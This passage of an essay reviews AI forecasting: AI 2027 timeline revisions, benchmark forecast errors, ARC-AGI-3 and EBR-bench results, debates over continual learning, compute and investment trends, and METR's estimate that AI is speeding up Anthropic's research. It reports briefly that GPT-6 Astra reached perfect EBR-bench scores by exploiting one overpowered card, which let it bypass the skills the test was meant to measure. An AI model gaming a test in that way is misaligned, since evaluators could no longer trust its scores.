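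Many of the qualitative predictions came true. The scenario described AI agents in 2025 as impressive but unreliable, with coding agents starting to change programming while personal assistants struggled to find users. The team also considers its section on coding automation in early 2026 very accurate. Its section on mid-2026 was less accurate. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, and that leading US companies had probably not reached the predicted level of security.

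### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The team's expected dates have moved about as much as the events they were tracking. After *AI 2027* came out, they moved later during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved them earlier, and two more updates did the same. The table gives median dates for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding:

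| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

New measurements explain only part of the shift in April. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four because of METR's updated results. But he also lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change did not reflect a change in any trend, and at a doubling every four months, it alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

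*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) made a larger revision. Everyone on the team now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed development. This is an AI that a company would keep even if the alternative to giving it up were dismissing all its human researchers, which makes it a harder milestone than an Automated Coder. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

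Lifland and colleagues moved their dates mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI's help with research, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their own model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. That could mean the model was badly wrong. But METR's estimate had a wide range, so the team may have moved its dates by a year or more because of one rough figure.

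None of these later dates has arrived, so they show how opinion changed but don't yet count as hits or misses. We can learn little from a single update, because Kokotajlo's view moved more than a year in one direction during 2025 and more than a year back in 2026.

### How large the errors were

Forecast errors measured in scores and in hours can't be compared directly, but both can be converted into how many months progress was ahead of or behind the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a SWE-bench score of 87% for January 2026. The actual score was 81%, which their curve reaches around October 2025, so progress was about three months behind.

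| Forecast | Looked ahead | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters, above 50% on MATH | 4 years | 3 years ahead of the forecast |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best SWE-bench score | 11 months | About 3 months behind |
| *AI 2027*, average pace as of August 2026 | 16 months | About 2 to 5 months behind |
| Greenblatt, 27-hour horizon | 15 months | About 4 or 5 months ahead |
| Cotra in January, 24-hour horizon | 11 months | At least 1 month ahead |
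| Cotra in March, 100-hour horizon | 10 months | 5 or 6 months behind, if the current pace holds |

The errors have no consistent direction. The MATH forecasts and Greenblatt's August forecast underestimated progress, while the SWE-bench forecasts and *AI 2027* overestimated it. The table is also a small sample, and an uneven one because people are more likely to write about forecasts that were interesting or badly wrong.

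Forecasters often seem to have assumed that the most recent surprise would continue. After a disappointing summer in 2025, Greenblatt expected slower growth, but growth sped up. After one remarkable measurement, Cotra expected much faster growth, but the next measurement was far lower than that growth implied. Cotra's January forecast, which relied mainly on the trend since 2019, was the most accurate. That may have been partly luck, because horizons doubled faster than that trend but the new tasks lowered the measured figure.

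Most forecasts that looked about a year ahead were off by between a tenth and a third of that time, and Cotra's March forecast was off by about half. If errors stay proportional to a forecast's length, a forecast of a milestone five years away would typically be off by six months to two and a half years. I suspect the errors would be larger, because the one four-year forecast was off by three-quarters of its length, and a longer forecast leaves more time for somebody to invent a new way to train models.

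The error from a wrong growth rate also compounds over time in forecasts of a horizon rather than a date. If Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time is wrong and 3.6 months is right, the forecast horizon is too short by a factor of 2.3 after one year, 5 after two and 12 after three.

### Did trends predict effects in the world less well?

Forecasts of benchmark results have not been consistently more accurate than forecasts of AI's effects in the world. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about SWE-bench but slightly too cautious about revenue, and respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. In a later comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's writers reported that revenue had risen further above the scenario's forecast and that the valuation now roughly matched it.

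Revenue may not be a fair test of whether forecasters can predict AI's effects, because it was already following a strong trend. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, so a forecaster could extend that trend without knowing what the models did for customers.

Forecasts did worst where the outcome depended on what governments, rivals or the public would decide. *AI 2027* wrongly predicted that China's government would merge AI projects. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the forecast's biggest error was about public attention to AI, at least by the survey the team had chosen to measure it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. It judges three of the essay's eight major predictions to be on track and four too open or too early to call. The one clear miss was a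 similar error, the prediction that openly available models would fade.

How much AI speeds up the work of AI companies matters most to these forecasts, but it is difficult to measure. The AI Futures Project judged that progress on this measure was behind its own scenario, mainly because, after publication, it lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Estimates of the speed-up for programmers in 2026 range from 1.04 times in a METR study, which METR thinks is biased downward, to an average of four times in a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well overestimate it. A forecast that programmers' speed would double could therefore be graded as too high or too low, depending on which figure the grader trusts.

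## Would more scaling supply the abilities that current systems lack?

Those forecasts all extended abilities that models already had to some degree. Trends are less useful for abilities that models may lack altogether, and many researchers doubt that current methods will supply everything that broad competence requires. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report published in March 2025. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

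That survey predates nearly all the results below, and "current approaches" could mean several things. A respondent who took the phrase to mean ever larger pretraining runs could have answered "unlikely" while expecting reinforcement learning to succeed. Claims from critics who named particular missing abilities are easier to check.

### Learning new tasks efficiently

François Chollet objects that a larger model could do better on familiar tests and still fail at unfamiliar work. His objection follows from the definition of intelligence described earlier, as efficiency in learning new skills.

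Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids related by a rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it without training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later.

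Recent gains in puzzle-solving have not come only from bigger models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% to 91% in a year. The winning programs can run offline, so they don't depend on access to the largest commercial models. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and methods that adapt to a puzzle while solving it for the improvement.

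ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and the score compares how many actions a model takes on each level with the median among the people who completed that level. This is close to what Chollet meant, because it measures how much experience a system needs before it can do something new.

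When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best models scored under 1% on it. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% with the standard software around the model and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier version, using the adapted software, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledges that it was wrong to expect AI to keep needing more actions than people.

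The result answers Chollet's objection for games of this kind, but outsiders don't know how many similar games OpenAI's models had practised on. The games in the main test are private, but anyone can play the 25 public ones and build more like them. A model that had practised on thousands of such games would need few actions on the next one, though people also bring years of experience with games. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI, since every game has fixed rules and a definite goal.

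### Why one model gets two scores

The standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up gives every company's models the same simple interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this held GPT-5.6 Sol back. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history grew too long, the software also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI changed the software to keep the reasoning and summarise long histories instead of cutting them off, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

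| | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% (13.3% on the public games) | 38.3% on the public games |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Newer models did much better in both columns, so the set-up doesn't explain the progress since July. But comparing one model's score in the first column with another's in the second greatly exaggerates that progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as did TNW's own coverage.

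Neither set-up changes the model's parameters, so the 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from how much of its earlier reasoning the model can still access. With the adapted software, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with extended reasoning switched off, well above its best standard score. It could evidently work out the games but was worse at recording everything it would need later. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard set-up. That seems demanding, because people would presumably also do worse if they forgot their reasoning after every move.

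The software around a model can also hide an ability the model already has. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached about 99% on the public games without further training. This is weaker evidence than a score on private games, because anyone designing such software can study the public ones.

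### The case that models don't learn on the job

Games that last a few hundred moves say little about learning over months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that this was the main thing missing. Patel's argument has four parts:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements.
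2. A model loses what it has learned about a user when the session ends, because its parameters stay the same.
3. Written notes can't carry most of this knowledge into the next session.
4. More training therefore gives a model a better start in a job without letting it improve there as an employee would.

To illustrate the third point, Patel imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play, however good the notes became. Patel had spent over a hundred hours using language models to build tools for the podcast. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became useful after about four paragraphs of corrections, but the improvement was lost in the next session.

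Patel also argued in a December 2025 essay that developers would have little reason to train so many skills into models in advance if the models were close to learning as people do. Grilo (2026) reposted the essay as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

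Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, raised a more basic objection in a September 2025 interview with Patel. He argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say, whereas people and animals learn to predict what will happen. In his view, an agent with a goal can act, see the result and correct itself, but a model that imitates text has no such goal. It therefore gets no feedback in ordinary use when it is wrong, and training it on more text would not change that.

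Reinforcement learning partly addresses Sutton's objection, because models now train on the results of their own actions. But most of that training ends before anyone uses the model. Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagree about whether such training could turn a model that imitates into one that keeps learning, or developers would have to build a different kind of system from the start.

Ryan Greenblatt replied to Patel that the difference is one of degree. He argued that people learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both, and they can make up for slow learning with more training. Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computing over a lifetime, and he expected training runs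 of 10^27 FLOP soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. A model could therefore become very good at known jobs without learning efficiently, though this helps less with a job that nobody has practised for.

### A board game as a test of learning

EBR-bench, the board-game test mentioned earlier, directly measures learning from experience. In the game, Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness and pursues 21 objectives, which takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI chose it partly because few people write about it, so models probably haven't memorised good strategies. Another reason was that it consists mostly of cards, so poor vision matters little. Models played 10 or 30 games, could keep notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count.

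Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports the first results, from July. An expert human achieved 20 objectives. The models scored far lower and did not improve with repeated play. Recent models did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

The models' mistakes were fairly basic. Players lose cards to obstacles and hostile animals, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and a player who moves at random loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, so their days lasted about eight rounds instead of 15. They also experimented too little. The choice of deck can roughly double the best possible score, yet each model used the same type of deck in at least half of its practice games.

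By autumn the scores were much higher. Benjamin Ou of Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts because it had learned to exploit one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch then banned the card because it let players bypass most of the skills the game was supposed to test. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the best models now score higher on average than the median human player.

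A model could still score high without learning if it played well from the start, so Epoch also calculates a learning score. This is the better result from the last two games of a ten-game run, minus the best result from a separate two-game run. In July the learning scores were zero or negative, within the margin of error. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three.

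The claim that models don't learn from practice was roughly right for Earthborne Rangers in July but wrong by October, though the gains are still modest. Until September, Epoch also ran 18-game tests and found that the additional practice made little difference, although people can need dozens of games to master Earthborne Rangers.

### Can notes replace changes to the model?

Everything the models learned in Epoch's test had to fit in their notes or in summaries of earlier play. The software usually summarised the history once it reached 250,000 tokens, which happened several times in a single game. A game that takes a person two or three hours therefore produced at least about half a million tokens, and even a million-token context window could hold only about two games. At that rate, a working month of 167 hours would produce nearly 30 million tokens. A model cannot hold a month's work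 in its context window, so it depends on choosing well what to write down.

Longer histories did not always help either. GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher when the software summarised its history at 250,000 tokens than when it waited until the context window was nearly full, while Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points lower with the earlier summary. An outside audit of the test found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors also thought the models could learn more than they did in this set-up.

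Epoch gave the July models a guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of, but they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. The models had trouble both producing advice and applying it, as Patel's saxophone students would. A later guide with explicit steps had a larger effect.

Tests on more ordinary work are also mixed. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* describes CL-Bench, in which Asawa, Glaze and colleagues gave models sequences of related tasks such as querying a database or forecasting a disease outbreak. Leaving the earlier tasks in the model's context worked better than products designed to give models a memory. A generally stronger model also does not necessarily benefit more from experience. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first with an average reward of 0.196, slightly ahead of the newer and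 larger Claude Opus 4.7 with about 0.18.

Notes probably work best for lessons that people can put into words, such as a customer's rules for invoices. Every copy of a model can read them at once, which is an advantage over human memory. They work poorly for skills that are hard to describe, such as a video editor's sense of what an audience enjoys. An *AI 2027* co-author suggested in a comment on Patel's essay that developers could retrain models weekly, and eventually daily, on records of their work. Retraining would change the parameters themselves, but it is much cruder than the way people learn.

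ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), whose tasks run for at least 12 hours, reports scaling laws for learning from an environment. If such laws hold up, forecasters could extrapolate learning from experience like any other ability. Epoch's learning scores cover only a few months, which is too short a period to extrapolate from.

### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that acting competently requires a model of how the world responds to actions. Because people learn much of this as infants and have no reason to describe it, it never appears in writing, and more text can't supply it.

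In 2024 LeCun argued that text carries too little information to teach a model how the physical world works. He calculated that a large language model trained on about 10^13 tokens has taken in 2 × 10^13 bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and receives around 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerves, which comes to about 10^15 bytes, or roughly 50 times as much. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of what the eyes take in changes little from one second to the next, and blind children learn about the physical world without sight. Developers also now train their leading models on images as well as text.

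In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text model, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, chat models were answering such questions correctly. But describing what happens to the object is much easier than moving the table without knocking the object over.

The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the broader claim that these systems can't build models of an environment. GPT-6 Astra kept track of each game in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. Marcus (2026), who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he felt vindicated, but that the key question was how robust the ability is. The same move always has the same effect in a grid game, unlike in a physical task such as handling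 a pile of laundry.

There is less evidence from robots, and it is less encouraging. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil expects AI systems in 2027 to control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. This is one person's forecast, but it is modest for systems that already settle famous problems in mathematics. The slow progress of Tesla's self-driving software, described earlier, also suggests that physical skills follow a separate trend.

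A shortage of data may explain much of this. Developers had the whole internet to teach models language, but nobody has recorded a comparable amount of physical work. Patel made the same point about computer use in a 2025 essay, quoting the company Mechanize, which asked readers to imagine training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980. With so little text, more computing power would not have helped much.

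Broad competence as defined here covers cognitive work, so a system could achieve it without being able to do physical tasks such as folding a shirt. Weak spatial understanding would still matter in cognitive work such as architecture and product design.

### What the shrinking list of missing abilities shows

Defenders of scaling reply that models have repeatedly gained abilities that critics said they lacked, such as doing three-digit arithmetic, telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, solving ARC-AGI puzzles, and learning from repeated games. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a CBMM talk at MIT, shows AI passing human scores on new benchmarks faster and faster. AI took until 2015 to pass the human score on a benchmark from 1998, but took much less time on later ones.

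This record is a good reason to doubt claims that models will never do something. It is weaker evidence that the remaining gaps will close, because the abilities that models gained were mostly testable, and developers can train for what they can test. For example, a list of ten missing abilities might include six that are easy to test, each with a 50% chance of being solved in a given year, and four that are hard to test, each with a 5% chance. On average, about a third of the list would be solved in the first year. By the fourth year, most of the remaining abilities would be hard to test, and only about an eighth of what remains would be solved that year.

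Scaling alone did not supply all the abilities that earlier systems lacked. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score with software, and reasoning models needed a new kind of training. Developers with more computing power can try more such ideas, but scaling laws don't predict when the next good one will come.

### Why Patel changed position

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work. Patel made a much bolder forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

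The main reason was that an AI system had just solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours. Toby Ord had pointed out that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved the problem without being able to do either, and that AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better or cheaper to train, which they can measure.

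In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published 11 days later, Patel still held that current models are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 could not do the job of Patel's video editor. Patel did not conclude that models had learned to learn, but did change position on who will find the missing method. Patel now expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce systems as generally capable as people. The *AI 2027* writer had made much the same argument in the comments in 2025, but Patel was not persuaded then.

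Other forecasters shortened their estimates in the same weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought many were correcting an earlier failure to update and worried that some were now overreacting. In December, Patel noted that AI had not yet automated any white-collar job end to end, but thought it would probably start to within a year or two (quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia, 2026).

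The new argument depends on a measure of general learning that automated researchers can raise scores on without gaming it. Cindy Wu objected that defining such measures is most of the work. Patel suggested several, including how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. EBR-bench is close to that test, and Epoch had to change its rules within three months because a model found a card that let it skip most of the game.

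## Can the growth in inputs continue, and does AI-assisted research change the trend?

A trend in AI capabilities over time continues only while developers increase their inputs each year or make better use of what they have. So far they have bought far more chips, paid for more training data and found better methods. Progress could slow if chips or data ran short or better methods became harder to find, and it could speed up if AI systems took over the research that produces those methods.

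### How the inputs add up

Researchers usually divide the inputs into computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a developer gets out of a given amount of compute. They combine these into a single measure called effective compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. If this year's methods need a fifth of the compute that last year's needed for the same result, a training run of 10^26 FLOP this year is equivalent to one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with last year's methods.

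Suppose models gain ten points on some scale each time effective compute grows tenfold, and training compute grows fourfold a year. The base-10 logarithm of 4 is 0.60, so models gain 6.0 points a year. If that growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, the logarithm falls to 0.40 and the yearly gain falls by about a third, to 4.0 points. If better methods also triple efficiency every year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year before the slowdown and 7.5-fold after it, so the yearly gain falls by only 19%.

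The table applies the same slowdown to time horizons, assuming that they double every 3.6 months beforehand and that their logarithm rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute:

| What happens to methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Loss of yearly gain | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't improve at all | 4-fold, then 2.5-fold | 34% | 5.4 months |
| They keep improving threefold a year | 12-fold, then 7.5-fold | 19% | 4.4 months |
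| They slow down in proportion to compute | 12-fold, then 5.2-fold | 34% | 5.4 months |

The last row follows the reasoning in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which assumes that investment in compute also produces better algorithms. Because compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, the paper concludes that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons. As a partial check, it compares models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope in both families. This supports the link between compute and time horizons, but not the assumption that better algorithms depend on compute.

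### How fast do methods improve?

Nobody knows well how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same level of ability. Epoch AI's essay collects estimates with central figures from threefold to 20-fold, and some of the ranges around them reach into the hundreds. One method looks for successive models that reached a given level with less and less compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute, which, taken literally, implies a 240-million-fold improvement per year. Another method fits a statistical model to many systems at once, but it wrongly assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any moment.

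The essay's final estimate is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. If methods kept improving at the old rate, the slowdown in the example would reduce the yearly gain by 13% at tenfold and by 23% at twofold.

Progress in methods may depend on growth in compute, because some improvements are worth more in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating these trends to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. A forecaster who saw only that last figure might attribute it to years of steady invention, when much of it came from using one invention at a larger scale. If this is typical, progress in methods will slow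 when growth in compute does. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the largest figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

Better data is the other likely source of the gains. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and artificially generated text aimed at the tasks they care about. This explanation better fits Epoch AI's observation that abilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

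### Chips and electricity

The fourfold and 2.5-fold rates in the example are close to real ones. Training compute for frontier models grew 4.8-fold a year from 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Part of this growth came from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Runs much longer than a year seem unlikely because the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would drop to roughly threefold a year unless developers expanded their hardware faster.

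Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The largest training run can grow faster than the supply for a while by using a larger share of it. Suppose a company uses 10% of its chips for one run and its stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year. For the largest run to grow fivefold a year, its share of the stock must double every year. The share would reach 80% after three years and could not double again.

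Companies also need chips to serve customers and to run the agents that do the companies' own research. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) found that capacity to run agents has grown much faster than chip sales, largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents. Epoch expects this growth to slow. For now, the added capacity partly offsets slower growth in training by letting agents reason for longer or work in larger teams.

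Epoch's August 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined electricity, chip manufacturing, data and the delays inside very large training runs. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, used about 1/400 of that amount. If training compute grows fourfold a year from there, it will reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029, but if it grows 2.5-fold a year, it won't do so until early 2032.

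Electricity supply has kept up so far. The 2024 study discussed data centre campuses of one to five gigawatts by 2030, and Epoch's ranking of the largest sites put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in September 2026. But the study came out a month before o1, when a bigger pretraining run still looked like the obvious way to use more compute, so it couldn't account for how companies would use the capacity. It estimated which training runs would be feasible, and a forecaster who reads it as a prediction of actual runs will overestimate them.

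### Who pays

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives capital spending plans for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total of up to $740 billion is about 1.8 times the $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reported for the same four companies in 2025. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring spending to $4.3 trillion in 2029 alone. By comparison, these four companies and Oracle had committed a little over $3 trillion in total for all future years, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in October. That figure includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

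Investors have become less confident that this will pay off. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters attributed the worst day, 5 November, to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. The building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their operations bring in.

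A fall in share prices doesn't remove chips already installed or ordered, so any effect on training would probably take a year or more to appear. If revenue keeps growing faster than spending, AI companies can also increasingly pay for new data centres themselves. Todd calculated in May that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. If revenue growth slows while lenders are nervous, compute growth could fall well below 2.5-fold, and the example above would understate the effect.

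### Text and practice tasks

The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives an estimate of how much text training will need. Training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio this equals 0.3 × D², so the number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, some 55 times as many as LLaMA-3. The 2024 study projected that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available by 2030, counting images, sound, video and repeated use of the same text. At the low end, developers would run out of text before compute. At LLaMA-3's much higher ratio of tokens to parameters, the same run would need nearly eight quadrillion tokens.

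Reinforcement learning has a different supply problem, because its tasks aren't readily available on the internet. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how specialist companies make them. The companies divide the economy into increasingly narrow pieces, such as cross-border leveraged buyouts. For each piece, they hire an expert to design a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets, a job to do and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments. The post puts the industry at $10 billion and suggests that it could reach $100 billion within a few years.

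Developers can't run out of such tasks the way they can run out of web pages, but each new field needs its own experts. If skills transfer poorly between fields, developers will reach the least lucrative ones last. AI agents could lower the cost by interviewing the experts and drafting the tasks, which would be a modest form of AI improving AI.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on AI-assisted research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, whose headline estimate earlier sections used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the assessment was done. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment,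 though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

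METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that Anthropic just trained bigger models.

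A late start on reinforcement learning is harder to rule out. On nostalgebraist's reading, described earlier, in late 2025 Anthropic made the same one-time gain that OpenAI had made a year before. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration at that time, but it claims that AI now accounts for most of what remains. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that claim, along with most of the other key evidence, to avoid helping other developers. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

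Outsiders can therefore check only roughly whether the pace has changed, and they can't check why. Mowshowitz points out that public models alone are compatible with a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

Critics have also noted the timing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, sets METR's estimate and the missing evidence beside Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public that same month, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company about to sell shares benefits from appearing to make fast progress. But Anthropic's public statement in August was more cautious than METR's conclusion. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private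 version of the report, Anthropic said a factor above 2 was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator.

The difference matters beyond forecasting because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubled pace due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but says those models might already have crossed the threshold.

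### From a doubled pace to a tenfold researcher

A company that improves its models twice as fast must have sped up its researchers by much more than that, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The argument has three steps:

1. Effective compute grows through training compute and through better methods. Training compute hasn't accelerated, so better methods must supply the whole increase. If the two used to contribute equally, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
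2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights them equally, output grows with the square root of labour when compute stays fixed. Methods that improve two to three times as fast therefore need four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra arrives at about tenfold.

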